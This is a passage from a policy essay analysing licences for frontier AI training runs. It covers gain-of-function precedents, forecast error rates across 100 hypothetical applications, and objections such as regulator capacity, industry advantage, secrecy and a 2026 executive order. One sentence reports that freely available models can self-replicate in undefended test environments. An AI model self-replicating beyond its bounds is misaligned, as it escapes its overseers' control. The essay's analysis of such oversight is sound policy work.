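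One disputed case shows how both the forecast and the stop rule can go wrong. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, to study bat coronaviruses. NIH decided beforehand that the work fell outside the review, because nobody had shown that these viruses could infect people. As a precaution, it told the researchers to stop and report if a modified virus grew more than ten times as much as its parent strain. In October 2021 NIH disclosed that mice infected with one modified virus had become sicker than those infected with the original, and it accused EcoHealth of failing to report this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said the viruses studied were too distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19 to have started the pandemic.

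In May 2024 the White House published a stricter policy that defined "reasonably anticipated". An outcome meets the standard if people with relevant expertise would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood. They need not be confident that it will happen, though outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely don't count. This is a much better test than the undefined phrase, but the policy gives no figure for "non-trivial".

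The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave his science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. That deadline passed in September without a replacement. The order's definition covers research that could have serious consequences for society and that "seeks or achieves" certain outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful. Whether research "seeks" an outcome depends on what the researchers intend, as in the British draft's main offence on superintelligence, but whether it "achieves" one depends on the result, which raises the same problem as detecting an AI capability only after training.

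AI legislators could borrow the 2024 definition but would have to specify what probability of a prohibited capability counts as non-trivial. If the threshold were 5%, forecasts with errors as large as the published ones would flag many harmless runs. Legislators would also need someone other than the project's sponsor to make the first judgement. The pathogen rules worked mainly as conditions on federal funding, but private companies pay for most large training runs, so only a statute could impose a licence on them.

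### A hundred applications

Suppose developers apply for 100 runs in a year and, as in the earlier forecasting example, five of them would produce a prohibited model. This time the regulator's forecast is less accurate, catching 80% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flagging 20% of the harmless ones. If the regulator refuses every flagged run, it stops four dangerous runs, misses one and refuses 19 harmless ones. Licensing would then cut the share of permitted runs that produce a prohibited model from one in 20 to one in 77, but about five out of six refusals would be mistakes.

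A regulator can move the point at which it refuses. The table adds a lenient and a strict setting, with assumed error rates.

| Setting | Dangerous runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Dangerous runs stopped | Dangerous runs missed | Harmless runs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 5% | 3 | 2 | About 5 |
| Middle | 80% | 20% | 4 | 1 | 19 |
| Strict | 95% | 50% | 4.75 | 0.25 | 47.5 |

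Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one stops one more dangerous run and refuses about 14 more harmless ones. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one refuses about 38 more harmless runs for each additional dangerous run it stops. The right setting therefore depends on how much worse it is to allow a prohibited model than to refuse a harmless one. Refusing 38 harmless runs to stop one dangerous run seems excessive if the banned capability is a modest ability to self-replicate, which freely available models already show in undefended test environments. It would be justified if the banned capability is superintelligence and supporters of a ban are right about the danger.

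Nobody knows that the true number is five. If only one run in 100 were dangerous, the middle setting would flag about 20 harmless runs and have an 80% chance of catching the dangerous one, so about 96% of its refusals would be mistakes. The regulator would never learn whether a refusal had been right, because the refused model would not be trained. If it refused 20 projects a year and could never prove that any of them was dangerous, it would struggle to keep political support.

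Refused developers would also apply again. If each application for a dangerous run has a 20% chance of being wrongly approved and the errors are independent, three attempts give a 49% chance of at least one approval. Real errors would be less independent, but developers would also learn from each refusal what to change. S. 5616 gives refused developers an explanation, technical feedback and a priority second review. That is fair to a developer seeking to deploy a finished model, because officials can test the model again. A licence to train would need a rule that officials judge a revised plan together with the versions they have already refused.

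The regulator could treat a flag as a reason for more testing and let the run go ahead in stages, which is a far better use of an inaccurate forecast than refusing every flagged run. Suppose intensive tests catch 90% of dangerous runs before they reach the line, and ordinary tests catch half. If the 23 flagged runs get the intensive tests and the other 77 get the ordinary ones, the tests miss an average of 0.4 dangerous runs in the flagged group and 0.5 in the rest. The total of 0.9 is slightly lower than the one run missed under outright refusal without testing, and the regulator refuses no harmless run in advance. False alarms would still halt some harmless runs partway through. The 0.5 may also be optimistic, because a run that surprises the forecasters may get past the ordinary tests for the same reason.

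Refusing a licence would still make sense if the danger could begin during the run, or if the forecast put the model so close to the prohibited capability that no test could come in time. Developers of the other flagged runs could also propose a smaller run first. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI did this voluntarily in August, holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller ones to check its safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behaviour.

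### Objections to licensing

Critics doubt that a government could judge these applications. The methods are immature, and officials would have few resources. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, reviewed a blueprint for federal AI rules and found that its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depended on methods that don't yet exist. S. 5616 would authorise $50 million for its new office. If the office spent all of it on chips, it could buy about 1,600 H100s at 2025 prices, while leading developers train on tens of thousands. The bill would let the office hire up to 50 people outside normal civil service rules, and other agencies would lend it staff.

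The federal government's first attempts to review models have also gone badly, according to Warner and four other Democratic senators. In *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), Warner's office called the government's responses to new Anthropic and OpenAI models haphazard.

The best reply to doubts about officials' competence is that the developer would have to produce the evidence. An official doesn't need to be able to train a leading model to notice that a forecast has no error range or that the developer's last three forecasts were wrong. But an official who can't run independent tests has to trust the applicant's, which is how regulators come to depend on the companies they regulate. Anderljung and colleagues recommend outside experts, regular reassessment of the rules and waiting periods before officials take industry jobs. The strongest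 form of the objection is that a weak regulator could do more harm than no regulator, because its approval would make a dangerous run look safe. That is a reason to start by licensing only a few very large runs and to publish how accurate each forecast turned out to be.

Licensing would also favour the companies that already lead the industry. If an application cost $5 million to prepare, it would take half the budget of a $10 million project but only 0.5% of a $1 billion one. Requiring a forecasting record would increase the advantage, because only a company that has trained large models can have one. The leading companies also have a say in writing the rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked for mandatory national safety rules based on capability. Zvi reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a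 standards body by early 2027. *Frontier AI Regulation* also had contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although it did not represent their employers' views.

A company can benefit from a rule that also protects the public, so this doesn't make licensing wrong, but it does affect the design. A high compute threshold would spare small projects, and Anderljung and colleagues propose that the government subsidise smaller organisations' compliance costs. A newcomer without a forecasting record could accept more frequent tests instead. If the regulator sometimes refused the leading companies, licensing would burden them considerably, and they have mostly asked for rules that wouldn't do so.

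Secrecy is a more awkward problem. An application would contain the plan for a leading model, so a thief who broke into the regulator's files could steal every major developer's methods at once. For a dangerous capability, the file might amount to instructions for building it. S. 5616 therefore requires procedures to protect proprietary information, S. 5061 limits what outside researchers may publish about their tests, and S. 2938 provides for classified testing. But if officials decide in private, outsiders cannot tell whether they approved a run on good evidence. A regulator could publish the forecast scores, the thresholds, its decision and the eventual results, and keep the training method secret. Competitors would learn roughly how good a planned model was likely to be, which companies would dislike, but not how to make it.

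American constitutional law might also restrict a licence. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights, and that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens. On that view, requiring a licence to run a computation on a large cluster would be easier to defend than requiring one to work on or publish a training method. They also conclude that Congress would have to give an agency the authority, and point to the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent.

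For now the American government has rejected the idea. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard. Developers can instead choose to give the government access up to 30 days before release. AI Central's newsletter article *Free to Build* notes that the order puts no binding limits on development. It adds that an earlier draft reportedly had 90-day review periods, which the White House shelved after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Supporters of the order argue that licensing would slow American companies while foreign ones carried on.

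An executive order sets present policy but doesn't limit what the law could require, because it doesn't bind Congress and a later president can revoke it. But this order rejects even the weaker licence to release, which shows how far a licence to train is from adoption. Proposals in Congress don't bring one closer either. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a House draft that would license outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, and would override state laws on the training of leading models. Illinois had just passed a requirement for annual independent audits, the first in any state according to ML Strategies, a consultancy.

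Foreign competition is a stronger objection to a national licence than to an international one. If the United States alone refused 23 of 100 runs, some of the developers might train abroad, and rival countries would not have to apply. MIRI's draft treaty is meant to address this by putting American and Chinese inspectors at the same sites. A national licence could still prevent breaches by domestic companies, which now include most of the developers closest to the prohibited capabilities. It would also produce a record of forecasts and results, which no government has yet and which the American and Chinese governments would need before either could trust the other's approvals.
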